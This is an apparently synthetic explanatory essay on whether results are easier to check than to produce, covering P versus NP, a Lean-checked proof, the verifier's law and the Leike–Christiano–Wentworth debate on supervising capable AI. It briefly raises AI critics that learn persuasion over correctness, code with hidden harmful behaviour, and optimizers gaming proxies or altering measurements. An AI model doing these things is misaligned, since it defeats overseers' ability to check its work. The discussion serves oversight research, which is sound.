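# Whether results in the world are easier to check than to produce

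## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

In mathematics and programming, many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Solving a sudoku requires trying many combinations of digits, while checking the finished grid only requires confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Researchers describe this as an asymmetry between generation and verification. Generation, or *producing*, means finding or carrying out an action, plan or object meant to meet a goal. Verification, or *checking*, means establishing whether a given action, plan or object meets the goal.

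The asymmetry matters for artificial intelligence because people want to use AI systems for work they could not do themselves. If checking stays easy, a person can leave the hard part to a machine and reject whatever fails. The mathematician and consultant John D. Cook (2024) concludes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI answer is acceptable where verifying it is far easier than generating it. It is much less clear how far that reasoning applies beyond mathematics and code. Governments, firms and AI systems also take actions whose results arrive years later, affect many people slightly, and can be seen only by comparing them with what would have happened otherwise.

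### P, NP and certificates

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. Stephen Cook (2022) explains in *The P versus NP Problem* that P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed polynomial in the length of the input. A polynomial is an expression such as n² or n³. With n² steps, doubling the input quadruples the work. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra choice doubles the work, and the method soon becomes impractical on any computer, even for problems of modest size.

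NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers come with a *certificate*, which is extra evidence that lets an algorithm check the answer in polynomial time. Easy checking of "yes" answers is therefore part of the definition of NP.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Even with access to every friendship on Facebook, there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But given a list of 300 names, called a certificate, a computer can quickly check all 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

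If no such group exists, no list of names can show that, and nobody has found a short certificate of absence that works in general. John Cook similarly argues that showing a solution to any problem proves that one exists, but someone who reports that there is none may not have looked hard enough. Some problems do have certificates for negative claims. In linear programming, a way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, the solver can supply a certificate that no better plan exists, and a phone could then verify what a large computer worked out. Safety claims are often negative too. For example, "this policy harms nobody" means that no harmed person exists.

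Nobody has proved that producing is harder than checking, even for problems in NP. If P and NP were the same class, every problem with certificates that can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP≠VNP, which concerns calculations built from addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, then said he was 96% confident that P and NP differ. A proof would not settle much in practice. As Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, P and NP could differ while existing software still handles the cases people care about well, or they could be equal but only through an algorithm too slow to use.

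P versus NP concerns problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. It gives no reason to think that the results of actions in the world, such as whether a policy raised earnings, can be checked quickly too. For some questions, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever halt, no general checking procedure exists at all.

### A proof and a program

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians get the tightest possible limit on the error in their estimate of how many primes lie below any given number.

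Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, instead of as a conventional paper. The problem had been open for 167 years, and checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, gives four grounds for certifying the proof. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

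In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that a check of all 175,187 files also finished on 21 November. Four days later, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, including one run of five hours. Understanding the proof took longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true before they could explain why, and a supervisor of a very capable AI system would like to be able to check its work in the same way.

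More computing does not protect against stating the question incorrectly. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that Lean verifies a proof of a different statement from the one intended. The Riemann proof was well protected against this mistake because experts had already agreed on how to state the hypothesis in Lean.

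Programmers usually check code less strictly, by running it against tests. A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. Someone who has written a function to sort lists might try it on an empty list, a list with repeated numbers and a thousand random lists. This takes about a second, and nobody has to read the code. But the tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, and a function that merely looked up stored answers would pass them too.

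A proof can close that gap. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. People still have to decide what "correct" means. For a compression library, the natural standard is that decompressing a compressed file should return the original.

### The verifier's law

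The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay, turned the asymmetry into a prediction. Under the verifier's law, the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. A good checker can supply as many lessons as the system has time for. Wei gives five conditions:

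- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Graded reward: the check can rank solutions, where a bare pass or fail could not.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons meets all five criteria. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by quickly guessing and checking. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any of them that can be solved.

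The evidence for the law is mostly the history of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade meet every condition except graded reward, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This history therefore supports the claim that AI masters checkable tasks, but it includes little evidence about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

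In Wei's account, checking is not always easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. People can also make checking easier by preparing beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for code. Lean and Mathlib are also examples of such preparation, since the one-day check of the Riemann proof relied on years of earlier work.

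### Outcomes and proxies

Low noise is probably the hardest condition to meet outside mathematics, because a checker there can rarely observe the *outcome*, meaning the state of the world that people care about. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome. One of Wei's examples of easy checking is that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. This is true if "works" means that the pages load. But if the goal is for the site to leave its users better off, working pages are only a proxy, and nobody can verify the outcome by clicking around.

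Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people make it a target. For instance, a training provider that earns a fee for every graduate employed after six months has a reason to enroll people who would have found work anyway.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found both the asymmetry and its limits in short fiction, where there is no agreed truth. They defined the gap between generation and verification as V − G, where G is the average quality of a single story by a model and V is the average quality of the story that the same model picks as the best of N attempts. The gap was positive from N = 2 upward and grew with N and model size, so the models could recognize better stories than they produced on a single try. This is a different sense of "easier" from the one in complexity theory, since writing N stories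 and comparing them takes more computation than writing one.

The same researchers then tested training against a fixed rubric, a checklist that a judge model uses to score each story. The training score rose nearly to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against those of the untrained model showed no consistent improvement. An AI model, GPT-5.2, judged those comparisons, so the evidence that the rubric score was a poor proxy for quality also relies on a proxy. Adding a new criterion every 100 steps kept a model improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human judges preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

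### A training scheme judged after ten years

A city might pay for a one-year course for unemployed adults in order to raise their earnings ten years later. An official or an AI system could write the plan in an afternoon. The closest example in Wei's essay is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to verify.

The scheme does best on graded reward, because earnings can be ranked in dollars. It does less well on objective truth, because people who agree that higher earnings are good may still disagree about whether success means a higher average or fewer people in poverty. It is also slow to check. Ten years is about 300 million seconds, and this *feedback latency*, the time between an action and the moment its outcome can be known, causes problems of its own. Scale is limited too, because a city could run twenty courses side by side but each would need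 its own trainees, whereas a computer can run thousands of candidate programs against the same tests. Finally, the results are noisy, because what someone earns a decade later depends on health, family and the economy as well as on one course.

Evaluators need a comparison group to check the scheme. Suppose, with invented figures, that trainees earned $20,000 a year before the course and $38,000 ten years after it. The $18,000 rise is a poor measure of the course's effect, because wages grow and many unemployed people find work without help. Evaluators need to know the *counterfactual*, which is what the trainees would have earned without the course. Nobody can observe it, so they estimate it from similar people who did not attend. If the comparison group's earnings rose from $20,000 to $36,500 over the same period, the estimated effect of the course is $18,000 − $16,500 = $1,500 a year.

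That estimate is reliable only if the two groups are comparable. People who volunteer for a course may be more determined than people who stay away, and might have earned more anyway. Where a course has more applicants than places, the city can hold a lottery, so only chance decides who gets in. The evaluators then have to follow both groups for a decade. If the trainees who did badly are the ones who stop answering letters, the course will look better than it was. Tax records help, though they miss undeclared work.

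The evaluators also need to define success before the results come in. They have to decide which year's earnings to use, whether people without work count as earning zero, and whether to subtract the losses of workers whose jobs the trainees took. Someone who chooses the definition after seeing ten years of data has a good chance of finding one under which the course succeeded.

A city can do part of this work in advance, much as programmers write tests before they need them. It can hold the lottery, secure access to tax records and publish its definition of success, but it still has to wait the ten years.

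The planners also can't attach a certificate to the plan showing that it will raise earnings. In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) notes that people already check AI-written proofs with Lean and AI-written code with tests, and predicts that the practice will spread to all other knowledge work. Documents would come with a checklist showing that AI models had found the facts accurate, the logic consistent, the central idea novel and the writing readable. Such a checklist would help a city council with many proposals to read, but it would cover only properties of the document. A proposal could pass every check and the course could still leave its trainees no richer, and the evidence about their earnings won't exist until the decade has passed.

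### Forecasts, evaluations and trust in the measurements

Disputes about checking often confuse three questions: whether a proposed action will work, whether a past action did work, and whether people can trust the measurements. The distinction hardly matters for a proof, because a proof that was valid last week will still be valid next year. The only remaining doubt is whether the software that checked it was sound and checked the right statement.

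Suppose the city first ran its training course in 2016. If it assigned places by lottery and kept good records, it could find out by 2026 whether the course had raised that group's earnings over the decade. But no study of those trainees can settle whether the same course will work for people who enroll in 2026, because that depends on what employers want in 2036. The measurements must also be trustworthy. If the training provider collects the earnings figures and the city pays it by results, even a well-designed comparison can give a false answer.

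A supervisor who must approve or refuse an AI system's action needs to know whether it will work, but can only check the results of earlier actions. If the supervisor instead rewards or corrects the system afterward, they can wait to see whether the action worked, though the system may keep acting in the meantime. Both kinds of supervision depend on measurements of the outcome, and an *optimizer* (a person, firm or AI system that searches for actions that score well on a proxy) may find it easier to change the measurements than the outcome.

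## The case that people can judge results they could not bring about

Some AI researchers think results are easier to check than to produce in many areas beyond proofs and programs. They think people can usually tell whether a result is good even when they had no idea how to achieve it. A supervisor could then let a more capable AI system choose the actions and judge the results. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano are prominent defenders of this view. Both have worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and Leike co-led an OpenAI team set up to solve it for systems smarter than humans.

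### Judging outcomes instead of teaching behavior

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a plan for training AI agents and explicitly assumes that people can judge results they could not bring about. Computer games come with a score that an agent can learn to raise. Answering email or running a business does not, so the user's judgment has to replace the score. In reward modeling, the user gives feedback on what the agent has done, and a separate model learns to predict that feedback. The agent then practices by reinforcement learning, with the predicted feedback as its reward.

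The plan works only if, for many of the tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" can mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights. The researchers offer this as an intuition and warn that the whole plan may fail.

A user can judge an outcome without knowing which actions caused it. Tracing a result back to the actions behind it is called the credit assignment problem. For example, someone who wins a game of Go may not know which of a hundred moves won it. A user who teaches an agent by demonstration has to solve this problem themselves, and the agent seldom ends up much better than its teacher. If the user instead reports only who won, the agent has to solve it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo turned a game with Move 37, which no human would have recommended. A teacher grading whole games would have rewarded the move,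 even though one grading each move would probably have marked it down.

This division of labor is easier in Go than it would be elsewhere. Only two players affect the result, the rules settle who won, and a program can play enough games to find out which moves help it win. A city that judged its training scheme by the trainees' earnings would get one result per decade, and the economy might have affected that result more than the training did.

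Leike and colleagues acknowledge that bare answers are an exception to the assumption. If an AI system answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the user can check it only by working out the answer, which was the whole task. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to judge than to produce. The explanation then serves as a certificate. But "Did the course raise earnings?" is also a yes-or-no question, and an explanation would help the city only if it contained evidence, such as the earnings of applicants who lost the lottery for places.

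The examples in the 2018 paper concern work too large for one person to judge alone, so the researchers add AI assistants. An agent trained on simpler tasks helps the user evaluate the next agent, which then helps evaluate the one after that. The researchers call this recursive reward modeling.

A user would ordinarily have to read all of a fantasy novel to judge it, but an assistant could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, each of which is easier than writing a novel. Writing a research paper may take brilliance and long work, yet peer reviewers routinely assess such papers, and an assistant could check that the experiments were sound and accurately reported. The researchers also compare their scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports. If everyone is competent, the company can solve problems that no single person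 could solve or even evaluate quickly.

A novel and a paper are complete when the user judges them. Only the company acts on the world over years, and that example assumes managers can tell how well their teams are doing. Leike and colleagues themselves list delayed effects among the reasons unaided people may be unable to evaluate an outcome, and give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. An assistant could summarize everything the gene had done so far, but it could only predict what the gene would do in twenty years.

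The user also has to split the evaluation into parts that cover everything important. If the parts leave something out, the agent may make it better or worse while improving the rest. For example, a city that forgot to ask whether its trainees displaced other workers could end up with a course that mostly moved jobs from one group to another.

### Evaluation in general

Leike (2022) later stated the principle more broadly. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he argued that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains, from formal problems in NP to ordinary life.

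Sports are one source of evidence that people can judge results they could not produce. A contest is worth watching only if most spectators can see who is ahead and playing well is so hard that the best players stand out. But this evidence may not apply to the economy, which nobody designed to have a score as people did with sports.

Shoppers can also compare smartphones far more easily than they could build one, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Employers can't spend as much effort judging an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. Leike reasons that their judgments still carry some information, because otherwise promotions and firings would be close to random, and firms that skipped evaluations would outcompete the rest. This argument is weaker than the one about phones, because firms may keep evaluating employees for legal reasons or out of habit.

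Academic research is another of the essay's examples. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested its reviewing by having separate committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

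Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would both accept 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of them and both reject 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, agreeing on 62.5%. The actual agreement of 77% was 14.5 percentage points higher. Agreement also shows only that the committees shared a standard. Leike accepts this limit, and claims that the principle holds for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, leaving open whether such papers advance knowledge.

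Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their makers claim, because buyers without a laboratory can judge them only by how they feel after taking them. Someone who feels better after a month of supplements might have felt better anyway, so judging a supplement resembles judging a late social result much more than judging a smartphone does.

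Checking is also hard when code may be unsafe to run. If an AI system might have hidden something harmful in a program, the supervisor has to read the program before running it, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Governments face the same problem with any policy they cannot try out safely. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike pointed out that nobody wants to answer the question "Did a human get harmed?" by letting an AI agent act and watching the outcome.

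Leike's own plan avoids most of these difficulties, because its goal is to have AI systems do alignment research. The 2022 essay lists as an advantage that nobody would need to supervise such a system using long-term real-world outcomes. In Filan's 2023 interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike explained that a person could judge a proposed research direction by whether it seemed better than any they could have thought of, without waiting for the project to finish.

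The 2018 assumption was about outcomes, but this later defense is mostly about documents that readers can judge as soon as they receive them. Evidence that reviewers can assess a paper in 12 hours is good support for the claim about documents, but gives little reason to think a council can assess what a training scheme will do over ten years.

### Buyers who can refuse

Christiano's argument starts from the fact that people already delegate work. John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) used the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever halt to argue that checking can be harder than producing. Christiano replied in the comments that most people's intuitions come from everyday experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and users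 can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. These cases matter for AI because they are the kind in which people want to delegate.

Christiano then considered a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet it by making a twelve-inch pile. But checking a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would take very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall". Christiano's solution is to ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program whose halting is in doubt.

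The buyer therefore needs to recognize only some of the good offers and can refuse everything else. A buyer who does this will turn away some good work, but will accept bad work only when it looks clearly good. Wentworth worries that a producer who wants to deceive will search for such cases.

Christiano's claim is also a comparison. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) describes Christiano as believing that checking is generally easy, but several commenters objected that he claims only that checking is easier than producing. A person may miss many of a chair's faults and still find it much easier to tell that the chair is comfortable than to build one. A critic of this claim would have to show that making a better chair from scratch is easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. Most people are plainly better off buying things that others made than making everything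 themselves.

People can refuse or return bad goods only if the faults appear early enough. A buyer can refuse a chair if its faults are visible in the shop, or return it if they appear within a few weeks. A city council can refuse a doubtful training plan, but every honest plan to raise earnings in ten years' time is doubtful when the council votes. If the council approved only clear cases, it would approve nothing, and the existing arrangements would continue without having passed the same test. If the council approves a plan and it turns out ten years later to have failed, the trainees can't get back the year they spent on the course.

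On Christiano's account, a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation to work, even if much of the fraud gets through. That is reasonable for work that comes in many small pieces, where a supervisor can learn from each failure, but less reassuring for a single large decision whose failure would be hard to reverse.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

Software security seems to count against this view, and Christiano agrees that establishing whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. A defender has to inspect every place where an attacker could have hidden a weakness. Christiano responds by applying the asymmetry again, this time to the search for flaws. Finding a security flaw may be extremely hard, but confirming one that someone has pointed out is usually easy. If an explanation leaves the supervisor unsure, the person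 who reported the flaw can prove it by breaking into the system.

Christiano looked at some entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once someone showed them. This evidence is informal, but it suggests a way to test the argument. If people could write software with a real flaw that remained hard to confirm even after an expert pointed it out, that would count seriously against the argument.

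AI-written critiques build on this step. In the simplest form of training from human feedback, an AI system writes some code and a person scores it. With critiques, a second AI model first reads the code and describes any problems it finds. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a critique that names an input, the line where the code goes wrong and what it does there. The person then has to check only that line instead of searching the whole program, and can score the code more accurately.

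Leike sorts such tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks by themselves, but for level-two tasks they need help from an assistant whose work they can judge themselves. If the assistant can demonstrate a bug only by writing a complicated test, they may need a second assistant to look for mistakes in the test, which would put the task on level three. The main difficulty is knowing which level a task is on, because an AI system better at this than its supervisors could tell when they have no reliable way to check its work.

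Debate uses the same step with two AI systems on opposite sides. Suppose one claims that a bridge design is safe and the other replies that a particular beam is overloaded. They argue until they reach a disagreement small enough for a human judge to settle, perhaps a single calculation, so the judge never has to evaluate the whole design. An audience member at Leike's 2023 talk, who did not really understand certain claims in quantum gravity, described doing something similar by getting two physicists to argue about them.

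Debate requires the debaters to reply to each other. In prover-verifier training, a related method that Leike described in 2024, one model tries to argue for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones, but the judge sees an argument from only one of them, and neither replies to the other.

One commenter in the exchange under Wentworth's post pointed out that confirming one flaw can't show that no others remain. A supervisor may fix every problem the AI critic reports and still have to decide whether the work is sound. The lack of further reports is good evidence only if the critic would have noticed a serious problem and reported it. To test the critic, Leike proposes planting flaws and training a copy of the model to tell flawed work from the original. If that copy detects many flaws that the critic never mentions, the critic is leaving out flaws the model could have detected.

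If people train a critic by rewarding the critiques they find convincing, it may also learn to be persuasive instead of correct, and they may then use its critiques to train the next system. Filan raised this in the 2023 interview with Leike, who called it a valid concern and proposed to measure it by deliberately training deceptive models and seeing whether the method exposed them.

Some true objections are also hard to prove. In a debate about whether a large number is prime, an honest system may have statistical evidence that it is not, but no divisor to show the judge. Leike replied in a 2022 essay that the system could explain the statistical test. Where an AI system has only an intuition it can't support, the supervisor should reject the work that relies on it, even though this means losing some good work.

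When results arrive late, people can still check an objection early if it concerns something that already exists. A critic of the training scheme might say that its records will lose track of the trainees who do badly. The council can confirm that now by reading how the evaluators plan to collect their data. But if the critic says that most of the trainees would have found work anyway, a correct claim may still take years to confirm, because someone has to follow a comparison group. Leike describes a similar case, in which an AI system designs a drug that it can't explain. People could run trials, but the trials would miss side effects that act very slowly.

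### The argument from social critics

Some people who hold this view extend it to society. Far more people criticize laws, markets and customs than succeed in building better ones, and they take this to show that judging outcomes is easier than producing them. In their view, social reformers can easily see that a norm is bad, so they mistakenly assume that replacing it with a good one will be just as easy.

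Leike has been more cautious about society, guessing in the 2023 talk that people become worse at evaluating as tasks rise through the levels, and that this is one reason institutions so often fail to serve their purpose. Leike gave the example of economic policy and was unsure whether there is any good system for working out which policies are good.

The number of critics shows that criticism is easy to produce. It would show that judging is easy only if the critics were also right, and they often contradict one another. If half the commentators on a minimum wage law say that it reduced employment and the other half say that it increased it, at least half of them are wrong, and tossing a coin to choose between the two answers would work as well on average. A verdict on a policy can be as short as "yes" or "no", so many people will give one even if nobody knows the answer.

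People who can bring about a result may also be scarce for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Reformers need money, legal authority and the cooperation of people who may lose from the change, which critics do not. Someone might know which rule would prevent traffic deaths but never get it passed.

Critics are most reliable when they describe results they can see. Tenants know better than any official how much of their income goes on rent. But when they blame a particular housing law, they are claiming that rents would have been lower without it, and living in the city gives them no special knowledge of that. Even in private life, feeling a result is much easier than finding its cause. In a comment under the 2024 post, Wentworth describes getting a sore neck at a desk and finding, after some investigation, that the position of the screen was responsible. The tenants' claim is harder to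 test than this, because a desk worker can move the screen and see whether the pain stops, but tenants can't live through the same ten years again under a different law.

In the invented figures for the training scheme, a trainee who judged the course by the visible $18,000 rise in earnings would credit it with twelve times its real effect of $1,500. Trainees could also underrate the course. If a recession had cut their earnings from $20,000 to $19,000 and the comparison group's to $15,000, the course would have left them $4,000 a year better off, but many of them would have called it a failure.

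Social critics can still point to a specific flaw that others can confirm, as Christiano wants AI critics to do. If someone reports that a benefits office turned away people who qualified, an inspector can compare the files with the rules. But this depends on somebody noticing the harm. If a pollutant raised the number of people who develop a disease from 10 in 1,000 to 11, none of the 11 could tell from their own illness whether the pollutant had caused it, so there might be no critics.

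## The case that many important results cannot be checked cheaply

NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this undermines the usual lesson from P and NP, that checking an answer is easier than producing one. NP supports the lesson only for problems that people have already selected for easy checking, and leaves open whether a new problem, such as raising earnings ten years from now, is one of them.

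### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether computer programs halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Some never do, because they contain a loop with no way out. It is easy to write a program that halts, since one line that prints "hello" is enough. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose such a checker, H, existed. A programmer could use H inside a new program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

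Other properties of programs have the same problem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, such as ever producing a zero. The Cambridge research center CSER traces the argument to Rice in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, its reply to a paper that applied these results to AI.

Turing's result applies to a checker that has to handle every program. Several people replied to Wentworth that a buyer who wants a single program that halts can avoid the problem. The buyer can demand a proof with the program and reject both if the proof is too hard to follow. Or the buyer can refuse unclear cases, as Christiano would with a sand pile of doubtful height. One commenter's rule was to accept programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. All such programs halt, and a computer can confirm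 that a program follows the rule just by reading it.

Linux uses a rule like this for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that never stopped there could freeze the machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier first rejects programs with loops. It then simulates every instruction along the possible paths through the program and rejects any step it can't show to be safe, such as reading from a storage slot that nothing has filled.

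This policy rules out many harmless programs. Programmers who needed a loop had to write out each repetition separately, which was not always possible. Later versions accept loops with a fixed limit, but according to eBPF Docs, a reference site, the verifier must then check every permutation of the loop. A 20-instruction loop that runs up to 100 times counts as a few thousand instructions toward the program's complexity limit.

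Another example from the comments shows that the difficulty of checking can depend on what the producer hands over. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers. Someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the number is long enough. But if the producer also supplies the two primes, checking takes a moment.

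The computer scientists Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a related result about statements that describe what a program does. Finding true statements is harder than checking supplied ones if there are infinitely many possible statements. The two tasks are equivalent if there are only finitely many, because anyone who can check a statement can find the true ones by checking them all.

However, certificates can be harder to produce than correct answers. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 2,328 tasks from a competition for program-checking tools. In each task, a model had to predict whether a program halts on every input. A model that predicted "no" also had to supply a certificate, which was a cycle of states that the program could repeat forever. Standard software can check such a certificate in under a second.

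The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about as well as the leading specialist tools. But only about 41% of their correct "no" answers came with a valid certificate, so requiring one would have meant rejecting more than half of those answers. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The replies to Wentworth therefore work when the measurer can insist on a certificate and can afford to refuse good work that lacks one.

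### Certificates for actions in society

Some social actions can come with a certificate, which is a way of verifying them. Cunningham suggests asking an AI model to provide one with its answer. In Cunningham's examples, a tax return could come with a check against each tax rule, an insurance decision with a comparison to close precedents, and an infection prevention plan with a check against the relevant protocols. Each certificate compares the document with others that the reader can look up.

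Cunningham expects properties whose truth lies in the world to stay expensive to verify. Whether an infection prevention plan works is one of them.

A city council can ask a training provider for evidence of things that have already happened, such as hiring qualified teachers and setting aside money for refunds. But any claim about what the provider's graduates will earn in ten years rests on assumptions, for instance that employers will still want these skills and that graduates will stay in the region. A logician could confirm that higher earnings follow, but the council would still have to decide whether to believe the assumptions.

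Wentworth makes a similar point about refrigerators in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Suppose an AI supplied a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was the best choice according to Wentworth's long-term values. Wentworth could not check the proof, because it would have to include assumptions about those values, and Wentworth does not understand them well enough to tell whether the assumptions are right.

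Another commenter objected that this has nothing to do with NP, because nobody has stated the choice of a refrigerator as a computational problem. If someone could write a formula that scored any refrigerator correctly, a computer could score them all and pick the highest. That seems right, and it means faster computers would not help. A city that cared only about earnings could write down its goal, but one that wanted its residents to live better lives would have Wentworth's problem as well as the ten-year wait.

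Even when a result is known, it may reveal little about any one action. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it worked, that would show that every part was made correctly. Instead it fails, and the worker who made one small connector wants to know whether that part caused the failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that each worker independently has a 99% chance of doing the job right. The product then works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and fails 63% of the time. After a failure, the chance that this particular worker made a mistake is 0.01 / 0.63, or about 1.6%, only slightly above the 1% before the failure.

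City policies seldom succeed so clearly. A fall in unemployment doesn't show that every policy meant to reduce it worked, because some may have had no effect and others may have done harm.

### Proving that there is no serious flaw

A council about to approve a plan needs to know that it has no serious flaw, and proving that means ruling out every way the plan could go wrong. Christiano's argument from confirmed flaws is about proving that a flaw exists, which takes only one example.

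In the competition that Sultan and colleagues used, a model that answered "this program can run forever" had to supply one endless path, but a model that answered "this program halts on every input", which is a claim about all inputs, did not have to supply a certificate. The organizers could give 2 points for a correct "halts" and take away 32 for a wrong one because they already knew the correct answers, which nobody does for a new policy.

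Fixing flaws until an AI critic reports no more cannot prove that none remain, even if each review finds fewer than the last. Suppose a plan has 15 flaws that the critic can recognize, and the planners fix them as successive reviews find 8, 4, 2, 1 and then none. The reviews would have found the same numbers if the plan also had two flaws that the critic can't recognize, so the falling numbers show only that fewer recognizable flaws remain.

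Fixing one flaw can also create another. A commenter under Wentworth's 2022 post gave the example of a medical test, which can easily avoid missing a disease by calling everyone ill, or avoid false alarms by calling everyone healthy, but has much more difficulty avoiding both errors. Similarly, if people complain that a city's course admits those who would have found work anyway, the city might admit only the long-term unemployed and then find that the course is too fast for them.

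A proof can sometimes cover every possible input to a computer program, but it cannot cover every consequence of a policy, because those consequences do not form a definite set. Planners could study the effects of a training course on trainees, employers, other workers and the city budget, and still miss that the course had drawn the best teachers away from the local schools.

Cryptography is an intermediate case, because its problems are mathematical but a cipher is secure only if no practical attack on it exists. In a discussion under Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Christiano had no doubt that recognizing a good cipher is easier than designing one. A commenter replied with the example of AES, a widely used cipher that nobody has yet proved secure. Before people could recognize a good cipher, they had to discover the kinds of attack it must withstand, and the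 commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognize good ciphers.

The one-tenth figure is only a guess, and the comparison is a little unfair to Christiano, because what people learned about attacks also helps them judge every later cipher. But the comparison is a reasonable warning about new fields, where nobody has yet done that work.

Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. His answer seems to defend the comparison successfully, because the stricter standard makes both jobs harder. But it doesn't help a supervisor who actually has to make sure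 that work contains no serious flaw anywhere, even if producing flawless work would be harder still.

### A chair and an air conditioner

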